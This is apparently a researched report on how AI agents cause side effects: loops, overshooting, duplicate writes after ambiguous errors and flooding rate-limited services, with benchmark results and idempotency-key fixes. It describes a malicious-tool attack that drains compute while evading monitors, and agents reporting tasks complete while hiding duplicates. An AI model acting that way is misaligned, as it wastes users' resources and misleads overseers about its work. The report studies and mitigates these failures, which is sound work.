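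Models have since become much better at this. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and adds complications such as adversarial suppliers. *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes Andon Labs, the company behind both tests, as writing that the best models no longer struggle with long-term coherence. By the time its co-founder Petersson gave the conference talk *Vending-Bench* (2026), the company was paying more attention to misconduct, such as agents fixing prices with competitors. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a later contest with an average balance of $11,182.

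A vending business never finishes, so tests that simulate one reward an agent for carrying on. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several successors to these tests, set in online shops and a supermarket, and notes that they mainly score the accumulated financial result. An agent that sent every supplier five needless emails a day could still get the top score. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tries to detect "meltdowns" into incoherent looping by measuring the entropy, or unpredictability, of an agent's tool calls in a moving window. This measure describes the pattern of the calls but doesn't show whether they were needed.

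### Instructions that drop out of the record

During a long run, an agent can also lose the instruction that would have stopped it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the harness eventually has to shorten the record, often by replacing older turns with a summary. If a user writes "send one test message, then wait for my approval" and the summary includes only the mailing task, the model won't see the restriction on the next turn. Continuing to send messages may then be reasonable given the text it has.

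OpenClaw has some protection against this. According to Shapira and colleagues, it prompts the agent to save important information to memory files before the record is compressed. OpenClaw also inserts its standing instruction files into the model's input on every turn. A rule in one of those files should therefore survive, but whether a rule given only in conversation survives depends on whether the agent saved it as important.

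It is unclear how often compression causes agents to keep acting when they should stop, and breakdowns can happen without it. Backlund and Petersson's harness kept only the latest 30,000 tokens in most runs. Across nine models, they found almost no correlation (0.167) between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day it stopped selling anything. They conclude that the breakdowns were not directly related to full memory.

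The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends largely on one model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81. That doesn't prove that memory was to blame, because an agent that uses more messages per simulated day will fill its memory and reach the 2,000-message limit on earlier days. Individual cases are more convincing. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling after 8 days on average, but its memory took 32 days to fill, so lost text can't explain its typical failure.

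### Carrying on past the target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) used a setting without most of the complications of a business. In one test, a model had to keep two quantities near fixed targets while both drifted at random. At each step it chose how much to add to each, and it received a score that fell if either quantity was too low or too high. Once a quantity was at or above its target, the right choice was to add nothing.

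Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini were each run ten times, for 100 steps per run. Both could handle a single quantity, but with two they often did well for a while and then began adding too much to one of them. In one run, GPT-4o mini was still within four units of both targets at step 41, but it kept adding to the second quantity and had overshot by 227 units at step 100. In another run, it added increasing amounts and ended nearly 11,000 units over. The input was far below the model's limit, so the model hadn't run out of room for its instructions.

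Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several hypotheses. The most relevant to side effects is *self-imitation*, where a model predicts its next action from the pattern of its recent actions rather than from the task. Each repetition would then add another example to imitate. They also suggest that models fall back on maximising one thing when a situation confuses them. They didn't test these explanations against each other, and results from two small models from 2024 can't establish what current ones would do. The runs also had a fixed length, so the models could choose to add nothing but could not end the run.

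The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general reason to expect overshooting in *Superintelligence* (2014). His example is an AI whose only goal is to make at least a million paperclips. After it has made them, it can't be perfectly certain that it counted correctly. Making more reduces the chance that it has fallen short, and since it has no other goal, it has no reason to stop.

The same reasoning can apply to ticket 4312. Suppose that after one comment there is a 10% chance that the customer hasn't seen the news, and each further comment cuts that chance to a tenth. The second comment then adds 9 percentage points of certainty, the third adds 0.9 and the fourth adds 0.09. The gains never reach zero, so an agent that values only certainty should post forever. If it also counts each extra comment as a harm equal to half a percentage point of certainty, it should stop after the third.

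The tests give this argument very little support. The models in *BioBlue* lowered their own scores by overshooting, whereas an agent that maximised the score would have stayed at the target. Haiku treated the failed delivery as a fact in its emails, so it wasn't harassing its supplier to remove the last of its doubt. The robots in *ICLWorld* often declared success far too early, which is roughly the opposite of what Bostrom's agent would do.

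None of this refutes Bostrom's argument, which is about an agent that maximises the probability of one outcome and faces no penalty for acting. An operator could make an agent more like this by penalising it for every unfinished task but never for an unnecessary action.

### Loops that someone causes on purpose

Tool results can keep an agent going by accident, but an attacker who controls a tool can also do this deliberately. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which planted instructions drove agents into endless action loops with more than 80% success. Such loops often make the task fail, so a user may notice them.

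*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes an agent do unnecessary work but still lets it complete its task. The attacker controls a server that provides a tool through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The server draws the agent into a chain of long, unnecessary calls before returning the genuine result. In tests on six models with two sets of questions, the agent made the unnecessary calls and still completed its task in 76–96% of cases, depending on the model and question set. Without the attack, it completed 84–100% of tasks.

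Mistral Large had the largest proportional increase, 658-fold, from its normal 87 tokens per question to 57,255 under attack. That is nearly as many tokens as Ash and Flux exchanged in nine days. The ratio is so high partly because the normal answer was so short. The model with the smallest proportional increase, about 66-fold, produced even more text under attack, 85,037 tokens. Other work on the same hardware slowed by about half.

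The cost rose 658-fold, but most of it came from the length of each tool call rather than the number of calls. For comparison, the researchers gave a rival attack the same budget of six tool calls. They used a simulator with dummy tools, so the experiment measured wasted compute and didn't affect any external systems.

Monitoring caught fewer than 3% of attacks, whether Zhou and colleagues asked the model to judge if its own behaviour was suspicious or had separate safety models read the whole record. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited how much the attack could use, but for most models it still worked and used up much of the allowance.

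## Why does an agent repeat a write after an error?

An agent often repeats a write because it can't tell from an error whether the first attempt took effect. Trying again may do the job twice, but giving up may leave it undone.

### What a timeout leaves open

Suppose the agent on ticket 4312 posts its comment and the request times out, meaning that the harness stops waiting for a reply. Three things could have happened:

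- The request never ran, perhaps because the connection dropped first.
- The service posted the comment, but its reply never arrived.
- The request is still in a queue, and the comment will appear later.

The agent receives the same error each time. It can check the ticket, and if the comment is there, the write succeeded. If the comment is missing, it may be lost or only delayed.

An error reply can also leave it unclear whether a write succeeded. Stripe, a payments company, advises programmers in its guide *Advanced error handling* to treat a "500" reply, the general code for a server fault, as indeterminate because the operation may still have had side effects. In *MCP tool timeout error even though tool calls succeed*, a thread in LiveKit's community for voice agent developers, a user describes an agent that kept reporting failures because its Google Calendar calls timed out, even though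 the events were in the calendar.

In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) worked out the outcome of each response when the agent has checked and found nothing. In their simulation, the agent makes one decision, and any retry succeeds.

| Response | Request never ran | Request still on its way | Request ran, but the check was out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without the original key | 1 effect | 2 effects | 2 effects |
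| Give up | 0 effects | 1 effect | 1 effect |
| Retry with the original key | 1 effect | 1 effect | 1 effect |

The key is an idempotency key, the label that lets a service recognise a repeat. Without one, neither response is right in every column.

Whether a duplicate write is worse than a missing one depends on the write. Suppose 70% of timed-out requests never ran. Retrying without checking then produces a duplicate 30% of the time, while giving up omits the write 70% of the time. Most people would accept duplicates of a message that a server is down. For a $1,200 charge, they would probably want someone to check before retrying.

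A single ambiguous error usually causes one extra write, but the number can grow if the error persists. If a service carries out every request but none of its replies arrive, an agent that retries without checking whether the last attempt worked adds one comment per attempt until something outside the model stops it.

### The LIMBO benchmark

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built a simulated workplace called LIMBO to measure how often agents repeat writes and what prevents it. LIMBO has six services: social media, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agents had twelve kinds of task, such as announcing a release on two platforms, opening a ticket about it and emailing the team. Every instruction ended by asking the agent to do each action exactly once. Agents could look up most of their earlier writes, wait, ask a simulated on-call operator for help,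 or finish with a report listing anything they were unsure about.

In most runs, LIMBO attached one of twelve faults to a single write. Four were timeouts, in which the request never ran, ran but its reply was lost, ran 90 seconds late, or ran between 40 seconds and two hours late. Two were "500" errors, and in only one of these did the write take effect despite the error. Another fault stopped a batch of database rows halfway, and another made the network deliver a request twice. The other four were simpler failures, such as an outage.

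LIMBO kept a ledger of every effect the services carried out and graded each run against it. An agent that charged a customer twice and then refunded one charge still counted as having duplicated the charge. The study covered nine models and 25,930 runs. Most runs used a simple harness that Li wrote, and some used three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI).

The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate. Li classes six of the models as frontier models, and the two weaker ones are MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini.

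| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran, but the reply never arrived | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It ran, but the service reported a fault | "500" error | 8% | 47% |
| It ran 90 seconds late | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| It ran twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models did well in the first row because they nearly always checked before acting. When the request had never run, agents completed the task in 99% of runs and duplicated something in 0.6%, so they were not simply reluctant to retry.

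The last row shows a different kind of failure, in which the agent sends one request, the network delivers it twice, and the agent sees an ordinary success, so it has no reason to do anything. Eight of the nine models scored 74% or 75% here, which suggests that the figure mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's writes could be duplicated.

The models differed more clearly on late requests. In the next table, "checkable faults" are missing replies, misleading "500" errors and half-finished batches. In each case, checking the service immediately shows what happened.

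| Model | Duplicates, checkable faults | Duplicates, late requests | Every effect exactly once, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 69% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 71% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 71% |
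| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 51% |

The exact order is uncertain because there were only twelve kinds of task. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's 25% runs from 13% to 42%. GPT-4.1 completed only 87% of its planned runs, so Li leaves it out of the pooled figures.

The closing request to do everything exactly once reduced duplicates. When Li removed it for six of the models, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on checkable faults and from 58% to 71% on late requests. Most of the first increase came from the weaker models, which went from 29% to 51%. People seldom end an instruction that way, so ordinary use may be closer to the higher figures. The agents showed no sign of taking more care with irreversible writes. After an ambiguous error, they repeated an email or a comment without checking in 9.6% of runs, against 6.3% for reversible writes, though the difference could be due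 to chance.

These percentages don't measure how often agents duplicate writes in everyday work, because Li caused the faults on purpose. If one real write in 10,000 ran late and agents duplicated 56% of those, that would be one duplicate in about 18,000 writes. The simulated services copy the documented behaviour of real ones, but Li chose the 90-second and two-hour delays, and the operator always answered truthfully in the main tests. The contrast between faults probably carries over best to real services, since it follows from what an agent can and can't see.

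### A release post published twice

One of Li's transcripts shows how a careful agent ends up with a duplicate. Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce version 1.0.5 of a product called Juniper.

1. Claude posts the announcement to LinkedIn, and the request times out.
2. It lists the recent LinkedIn posts. The announcement isn't there.
3. It posts the announcement again, and this time the service confirms it.
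4. It lists the posts once more and finds one announcement.
5. It opens the ticket, emails the release team and reports the task as completed.
6. Ninety seconds after step 1, the original request goes through, and LinkedIn now has two announcements.

Claude checked LinkedIn before and after the retry, and both checks were accurate at the time. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault on the same task and also checked LinkedIn, but it asked the operator for help instead of posting again. The operator took 15 simulated minutes to answer, and by then the original post had appeared.

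Agents that never repeated the write nearly always got the right result. Among late-request runs, only 1% of the 84 with no repeat had a duplicate, compared with 69% of the 297 where the agent tried again within a minute. In the retried runs without a duplicate, the agent probably had an idempotency key or was repeating an idempotent write.

Waiting longer before retrying didn't help, at least the way the agents did it. All 123 that waited a minute or more produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose listings update late, and they waited for the documented lag, counting from the error. Suppose an email is sent 90 seconds after the agent requests it and takes another two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. It appears 210 seconds after the request. If the agent gets an error after 30 seconds and then waits two minutes, it checks the folder 150 seconds after the request,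 which is a minute too early.

An agent that declines to retry a write at one turn can still retry it later in the task. In one set of tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to retry on all 128 occasions, but in LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, it duplicated 65% of late requests. The two results aren't directly comparable because the tasks and settings differed.

### Why checking can't be enough

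Li proves that this isn't simply a matter of careless checking. The proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent.

Suppose an agent follows a rule guaranteeing that an email that failed to go out will be sent within ten minutes of the timeout. The Sent folder is two minutes behind, and the mail service doesn't accept idempotency keys.

In the first situation, the original request is lost, so the agent must send the email again by the tenth minute. In the second, the original request is in a queue and will run after fifteen minutes. Until then, every search of the Sent folder comes back empty, as in the first situation. Because the agent has the same information in both situations, it also resends the email by the tenth minute in the second, and the original goes out as well after fifteen minutes.

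Waiting longer before retrying only increases the delay at which duplicates occur. If the agent always finishes within a time *T* and the folder lags by λ, any request that runs more than *T* + λ late will produce a duplicate. This holds for any policy that acts on what it observes, so a more intelligent model can't avoid these duplicates by searching more thoroughly.

An agent may be unable to tell whether its original request was lost or is still queued. It can refuse to resend, but then it fails whenever the original is gone. It can also ask a person who can see the queue. If the service guarantees that no request will run more than, say, two minutes late, the agent can wait two minutes plus the lag and then trust what it sees, but few services publish such a limit.

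Li varied how long a harness waited before checking. When requests always ran 90 seconds late, waiting 120 seconds produced exactly one effect in 99% of runs, while waiting 60 seconds did so in only 43%. When the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting five minutes produced exactly one effect in 67% of runs. Waiting an hour raised this to 84%, but the average run then took about 50 simulated minutes.

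An unreliable check can be worse than none. LIMBO's version of the social network X has no way to list posts, so agents can't check whether a post went through. When an ambiguous fault hit such a post, frontier agents asked the operator in 87% of runs and duplicated the post in only 13%. The duplication rate was 28–31% for non-idempotent writes that they could look up. The 13% comes from one platform and depends on an operator who could see what had happened, but it is plausible that agents have less reason to ask the operator when a search gives them an answer.

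### How an idempotency key works

A key moves the job of spotting repeats from the agent to the service, which knows what it has already done. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, set out how a service should handle one. The document is the October version of the internet-standards draft on idempotency, and it isn't yet a standard. For a $20 charge, it works roughly like this:

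1. The client makes up a unique label, usually a long random string, and sends it with the request.
2. If the service hasn't seen the label before, it charges the card and remembers the label.
3. If the same request arrives again with the same label, the service replies as though it had just made the charge, but doesn't charge the card again.
4. If the first request is still running, the service returns a conflict error, and the client can try again later with the same label.
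5. If the label arrives with different details, such as $30 instead of $20, the service rejects the request.

This also works when the original request arrives after the retry. The service carries out the retry, then recognises the original as a repeat because both have the same label.

Li's second proposition is that keys are sufficient to make a request take effect exactly once. It assumes that the service carries out each key at most once and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped, and that the agent keeps sending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. Every copy of the request, including any the network creates, carries the same key, so at most one takes effect. The agent doesn't stop until the service acknowledges a copy, so at least one takes effect.

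The proof assumes that the service stores the key for as long as copies of the request might arrive, but real services eventually delete it. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company may remove keys once they are 24 hours old in the first version of its interface, and it then treats a request with the same key as new. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes for its subscription-billing service. If an agent's retry succeeded there after one minute and the original request arrived two hours later, as can happen in LIMBO, the customer could be charged twice. An agent that wakes every half hour, like OpenClaw, might also retry just as the window closes.

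Resending a request until it succeeds isn't quite safe. If the first attempt ends in a "500" error, one version of Stripe's interface saves that error and returns it for every repeat, so an agent waiting for a success would keep resending. Stripe tells programmers to stop after 24 hours and find out what happened another way, such as by looking up the charge.

### What keys achieved in LIMBO

In LIMBO's normal setting, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accepted a key. Li then made all eleven accept keys, added a sentence about this to each tool's description, and changed nothing else. The overall duplicate rate for four models fell from 28% to 4%.

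| Fault | Few writes accept keys | All writes accept keys | All accept keys, and the harness adds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply never arrived | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| "500" error after the write ran | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Request ran 90 seconds late | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Network delivered request twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The agents attached a key in 98% of runs. With delays of up to two hours, keys plus a harness that added them produced exactly one effect in 94% of runs and took an average of 1.5 simulated minutes per run. The hour-long wait produced exactly one effect less often and took an average of 50 simulated minutes.

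Li estimated that the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates on checkable faults, but 8% on late and doubled requests, where what the service offered (keys and ways to check) accounted for 81%. A better model therefore helps a good deal with checkable faults but very little with late and doubled requests.

### When the key changes

A key prevents a duplicate write only if the first attempt carried it and the retry repeats it exactly. In LIMBO, agents retried a late request with its original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those led to duplicates. Twice the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. Both times the service treated the retry as a separate request, which created a duplicate.

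The key has to name the action, so that both attempts have the same key. Adding "-retry1" is a natural mistake if one thinks of the key as a name for an attempt.

Programmers make a similar mistake. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* warns against building idempotency keys from the time of the retry or a new random string, because the service then can't recognize the retry as a repeat. Stripe's libraries generate a key automatically and reuse it for their own retries, but Stripe says that an application which retries across separate calls to the library must store the key itself. An agent's second tool call will normally be a separate call, so the automatic key may give no protection when the model decides to try again.

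AWS recommends computing the idempotency key from the workflow, the type of task and the content of the request, so that the same operation always produces the same key. That works well for conventional software, but if a model changes one word of a comment when it retries, the key changes too and the service posts both versions. If a customer owes two separate $20 charges within one task, both can produce the same key, and the service then drops the second as a repeat.

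Li suggests that the harness should assign one key to each intended action and replace whatever key the model supplies on a retry. This would make a suffix like "-retry1" on the model's key harmless. The harness would still have to determine whether two differently worded comments are the same action, which may not be easy.

Seeing a wrong key can also stop some models from retrying correctly. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of GPT-5.6 a timed-out request, its original key and clear rules saying that only that key would prevent a duplicate. They also displayed a second, useless key. When they labelled it "Alternative key string", the version called Luna retried with the original key in 39 of 40 cases. When they labelled it "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the original key in only 10 of 40 cases, used the wrong key in 11 and didn't retry in 19. The other two versions, Sol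 and Terra, chose correctly every time. A long-running agent's record may well contain keys from several operations, though nobody has shown how often that causes errors in practice.

Keys also do little for an operation that stops partway through several steps, because they can block a repeated request but can't finish the operation or undo the steps already taken. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on simulated business workflows. When the service had finished the work and only the reply was missing, keys on every write eliminated duplicates, and the agents recovered in 97% of the trials where they could do the task without a fault. The researchers then interrupted four workflows in the middle of a change, with keys on individual calls. The agents recovered in none of those trials, and 82% contained duplicates. Li's proof avoids this problem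 by assuming that interrupted batches resume.

### Retries outside the model's control

Sometimes the software around the model repeats the write without the model deciding to. Many client libraries retry failed requests automatically and return only the final result to the model. Li simulated this with a harness that retried up to three times after a timeout or server error. The share of runs in which each effect occurred exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the harness created the duplicate before the model could check anything. Automatic retries can also overload a struggling service.

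Sah and colleagues similarly found that when a harness retried up to three times after any error, a missing reply led to duplicates in 66% of trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% with GLM-5.2. These rates reflect the retry rule more than the models' judgement.

Otherwise, the choice of harness mattered little. Agents duplicated writes in 26% of runs with Li's simple harness and in 27–30% with the three production harnesses.

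A harness can instead check whether a write took effect before allowing a retry. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested this in 300 simulated runs with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. The agents either activated a customer account and sent one welcome message, or recorded an invoice. After an ambiguous error, the harness checked the system's state and retried, at most once, only if the change was missing. At the highest fault level, this cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task.

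Those gains are probably smaller than they look. The instructions for the comparison agent told it to retry failed calls directly, without checking, and to leave out idempotency keys. The experiment therefore shows that checking beats deliberate blind retrying, but many agents already check. When Li added the same kind of check to agents that could use their own judgement, the results hardly changed. The share of runs in which each effect occurred exactly once went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol, stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5, and rose from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash.

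Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also tried a version that checked but never retried. In a separate run of the customer task, it produced duplicates about 20% of the time and completed the task 80% of the time, compared with 28% and 72% for the version that could retry. The experiment was small, but it fits with the LIMBO runs in which agents that held back did best.

Extra checking can make a strong model less careful. Li tested a fuller safety layer that told the model it would check before any identical retry. After late requests, GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator for help in 3% of runs, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The layer couldn't detect a queued request any better than the model could. Li recommends that a harness attach keys silently, or tell the model that an outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it.

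### Duplicates that the agent reports as success

Agents rarely mention the duplicates they cause. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs. In 80% of them it also listed nothing as uncertain, so someone who read only its report would have had no reason to look for a second post or charge.

Most of these reports were probably honest mistakes. By Li's figures, roughly 85% of the duplicates came from late or doubled requests. If the network doubles a request, the agent sees and reports only one success. It has less excuse when a request is late, because its record shows a timeout. Claude could have written that the first LinkedIn post had timed out and might still appear. A person could then have checked later and deleted one of the posts.

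A false report of failure can also lead to duplicates. The agent in the LiveKit thread said it had failed when the calendar events already existed, and a person who hears that may well ask the agent to create them again.

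## What happens when an agent floods a service with requests?

Repeated requests take up a service's capacity even when none of them changes anything. The service normally answers for a while, then slows down or starts refusing requests, and it may eventually ban the client. By then the agent may have used up an allowance it shares with other people.

### From slow answers to a ban

Suppose the company keeps its support tickets on GitHub, a service for hosting and discussing code, and the agent on ticket 4312 is stuck in a loop that posts a comment every six seconds. Ten comments a minute is a lot for a person but very little for a program, so GitHub accepts them all.

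On a smaller service, replies might slow down first, because each request waits behind the others. Slow replies can then lead to more requests. If the harness stops waiting after 30 seconds and the reply would have taken 35, the agent sees a timeout and may retry while the service is still working on the first request.

Large services usually enforce a rate limit before that point. The standard refusal is HTTP status 429, which *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines to mean that the user "has sent too many requests in a given amount of time". The reply may include a Retry-After header, which gives the time to wait before the next request, but the client can ignore it.

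GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* lists the limits for programs that use the service. The main ones for this example are:

| What GitHub counts | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| Requests from a signed-in user | 5,000 an hour |
| Requests without signing in | 60 an hour from each internet address |
| Requests in progress at once | 100 |
| Requests that create content | 80 a minute and 500 an hour |

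The looping agent stays well below GitHub's limit of 80 comments a minute, and it reaches the hourly limit only after 50 minutes, when it has posted 500 comments on ticket 4312. If the agent had written a script to post for it, the script could reach the hourly limit in just over six minutes. Either way, GitHub's general limit protects its servers but does very little for the people who follow the ticket, because it would let through about 4,000 comments in an eight-hour night.

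Once the client is over the limit, GitHub replies with status 403 or 429. If the reply includes a Retry-After time, the client should wait that long. If the client has used up its hourly requests, it should wait for the reset. Otherwise it should wait at least a minute, then exponentially longer after each further refusal, and give up after a set number of attempts. GitHub warns that continuing to send requests while over the limit "may result in the banning of your integration", meaning the program's connection to GitHub.

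A service can also revoke the client's key, suspend the account or block the internet address. Revoking a key stops every program that uses it, suspending an account locks out its owner as well, and blocking an address can shut out everyone on the same network.

The operator may get little warning before an agent reaches a limit. GitHub's replies include the number of requests left in the hour, so a harness can slow down as that number falls. But a client can't check how close it is to the limits on creating content, and GitHub may change those limits without notice. GitHub's *Best practices for using the REST API* recommends sending requests one at a time and pausing between writes. It also recommends subscribing to notifications instead of repeatedly checking for changes. An agent that relies on notifications while waiting for a customer's answer makes no requests until the answer arrives.

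### Who else loses access

Rate limits usually apply to an account, a key or an IP address, which people often share with the agent. GitHub counts comments posted through its website towards the same limit as comments posted by programs, so after the agent's 500 comments, the account's owner may be unable to post a comment explaining them.

The owner's scripts and most apps that act on the owner's behalf share the same limit of 5,000 requests an hour. The ledger agent that made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour would have used this up within 20 minutes. Some apps for large organisations have a higher limit of 15,000. If an agent runs as one of these apps and makes 10,000 requests on someone's behalf, it can still make 5,000 more, but that person's own scripts can't make any. Because the agent keeps working while the scripts fail, people may be slow to suspect it.

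An agent can also use up a request limit that colleagues share. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, such as testing new code, and the key it supplies normally allows 1,000 requests an hour for each repository (a project's store of code). An agent that loops inside one job can therefore stop other people's jobs on the same project. Without signing in, the limit is 60 requests an hour for each internet address, so an agent that checks a public page once a minute uses the whole allowance of an office that shares one address.

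If the service slows down, people with no connection to the agent's operator suffer. A large service can reduce this risk by limiting how much capacity each client can use. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large systems, suggests letting any one client occupy perhaps 25% of a server's threads, which each handle one request at a time. A looping client would then run out of threads while most remained available to other clients.

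A volunteer who runs a small server may have no such protection. Suppose the server hosts a project's archive and can run only one search at a time, and each search takes ten seconds. An agent that searches every six seconds sends requests faster than the server can finish them, although it makes only 600 an hour. The queue keeps growing, other visitors wait longer, and the volunteer has to find the cause in their spare time.

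### How one action becomes 256 requests

An agent that has to run a model before every call is a fairly slow client. To overload a large service, it would usually need to work alongside many other agents, run a script, or call software that multiplies its requests, for example through automatic retries.

Google gives the example of a database that is too overloaded to answer. Three layers of software separate the user from the database, and each makes up to four attempts before reporting a failure.

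1. The code in the user's browser sends the request to the website's frontend four times.
2. For each of those, the frontend tries the backend four times, which makes 16 requests.
3. For each of those, the backend tries the database four times, which makes 64.

If an agent takes the user's place and also tries four times, the database receives 4 × 64 = 256 requests for one intended action, while the agent's log shows only four tool calls. An agent with no limit on its attempts can keep trying, and each further attempt can add as many as 64 requests.

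This worst case requires every attempt to fail and every layer to retry that kind of error. Google recommends retrying at only one layer and using a distinct status for overload so that the other layers don't retry. With retries at one of the three layers, the agent's four attempts would produce 16 requests. Multiplied retries are more harmful when the database is working but its replies get lost, because the 256 requests could then leave 256 comments unless they all carry the same idempotency key.

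*Backoff* reduces the number of requests by making the client wait longer after each failure. A client that retries every second makes 3,600 requests in an hour. If it waits one second after the first failure and then doubles the wait each time, it makes only 12.

Clients that back off for the same length of time still retry together. Suppose a brief fault cuts off 1,000 clients at the same moment and each waits exactly eight seconds. The service then receives 1,000 requests at once, and if it fails under that load, the clients all retry together again. If each client instead picks a random delay of up to eight seconds, the service receives about 125 requests a second. Google recommends always combining exponential backoff with random delay.

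A *retry budget* limits the total number of retries a program can make across all its requests. Google's example allows 60 retries a minute, after which the program returns failures to whoever made the request without retrying. If 1,000 requests fail together and each may be retried three times, the program can send 3,000 retries without a budget, but at most 60 in the first minute with one.

An agent can undo much of the benefit of exponential backoff if the delay resets with every tool call. For example, a client library might retry after one, two and four seconds and then return the error to the model. If the model calls the tool again six seconds later, the library starts again from one second. Repeating this cycle sends the service four requests every 13 seconds, or more than 1,100 an hour, with no gap longer than six seconds. To reduce this to 12 requests in the first hour, the harness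 would have to carry the delay over from one call to the next and keep doubling it.

### When the service stays down

Retries can keep a service down after the original fault has ended. Suppose a server can process 100 requests a second and its users normally need 80. If a client gets no reply within a few seconds, it tries again, making up to four attempts in total. A network fault then lasts a minute and leaves a backlog of requests.

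When the network recovers, the server starts on the backlog, but by the time it reaches each request, the client has stopped waiting. The work is wasted and the client tries again. People still take 80 actions a second, as they did before the fault, but each action now produces four requests. The server receives 320 requests a second and can process only 100, and almost none of the people get an answer.

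The server can recover only if demand falls below 25 actions a second or the clients stop retrying. At four requests per action, 25 actions a second already produce the 100 requests a second that the server can handle. If an agent also tries each action four times, each action produces 16 requests. The server then receives 1,280 requests a second, and demand has to fall below about six actions a second.

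Bronson and colleagues (2021) call this a *metastable failure* in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. Brooker (2021) quotes their view that the root cause is the feedback loop sustaining the failure, not the event that triggered it. In the example, repairing the network removes the trigger but doesn't stop the retries. Another trigger, such as a short burst of traffic, could have led to the same state.

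A small overload can start the process. Google describes a server that can accept 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later along with 10,100 new requests, so the server rejects 200, then 300. If rejecting requests uses up much of its capacity, the server may not recover even if the original traffic falls to 9,000 requests a second. Operators then have to cut traffic drastically until the retries stop.

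In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, most commonly lasting between four and ten hours. Retries helped to sustain more than half of them. At least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were of this kind. Companies publish reports on only some of their incidents, so we can't calculate an overall rate from these counts.

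These incidents came from conventional software, and whether agents make such failures more likely is unclear. An agent adds another layer of retries, and many copies of the same agent might react to a fault in the same way at about the same time. But a model can read an error message and stop, which most retry code can't do.

### What agents do when a service refuses them

Current models usually stop when an error message plainly states that they have reached a rate limit. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 24 simulated tasks in which a service rejected one call. They varied only the text of the error and ran each model three times on each version.

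| Error text | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| An explanation that the call reached a rate limit | 5% |
| The same, plus "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The same, plus advice to wait a few seconds and repeat the named call | 88% |

The third message is GitHub's own wording. Xu and Wu found it while examining 150 popular servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. Of those servers' 30 rate-limit messages that suggested a next step, 20 said to wait and retry, and none specified which call to repeat.

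For the service, 6% is a fairly good result because the agents stopped sending requests, but the user is left with an unfinished task and may well start the agent again. The first row is more worrying for a struggling service, because agents often retried when they knew only that something had failed, and an overloaded service may be able to send only a general error or a timeout.

The 88% probably overstates how well the last message would work in practice. The agents had no clock and no way to wait, so they could only retry immediately, and the simulated service accepted the retry. A service that enforced its limit would have refused them again. The agents averaged 1.42 tool calls, too few to count as a flood, but the test doesn't show how often they would have retried if the refusals had continued.

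Earlier models also tended to give up. *ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) tested agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on simulated tasks such as booking flights. The agents completed about 94% of tasks when the only faults were rate limits, compared with about 99% when the only faults were timeouts. Gupta reports that the agents abandoned tasks after rate-limit errors instead of retrying. Each percentage comes from 80 runs, so the gap is only four runs.

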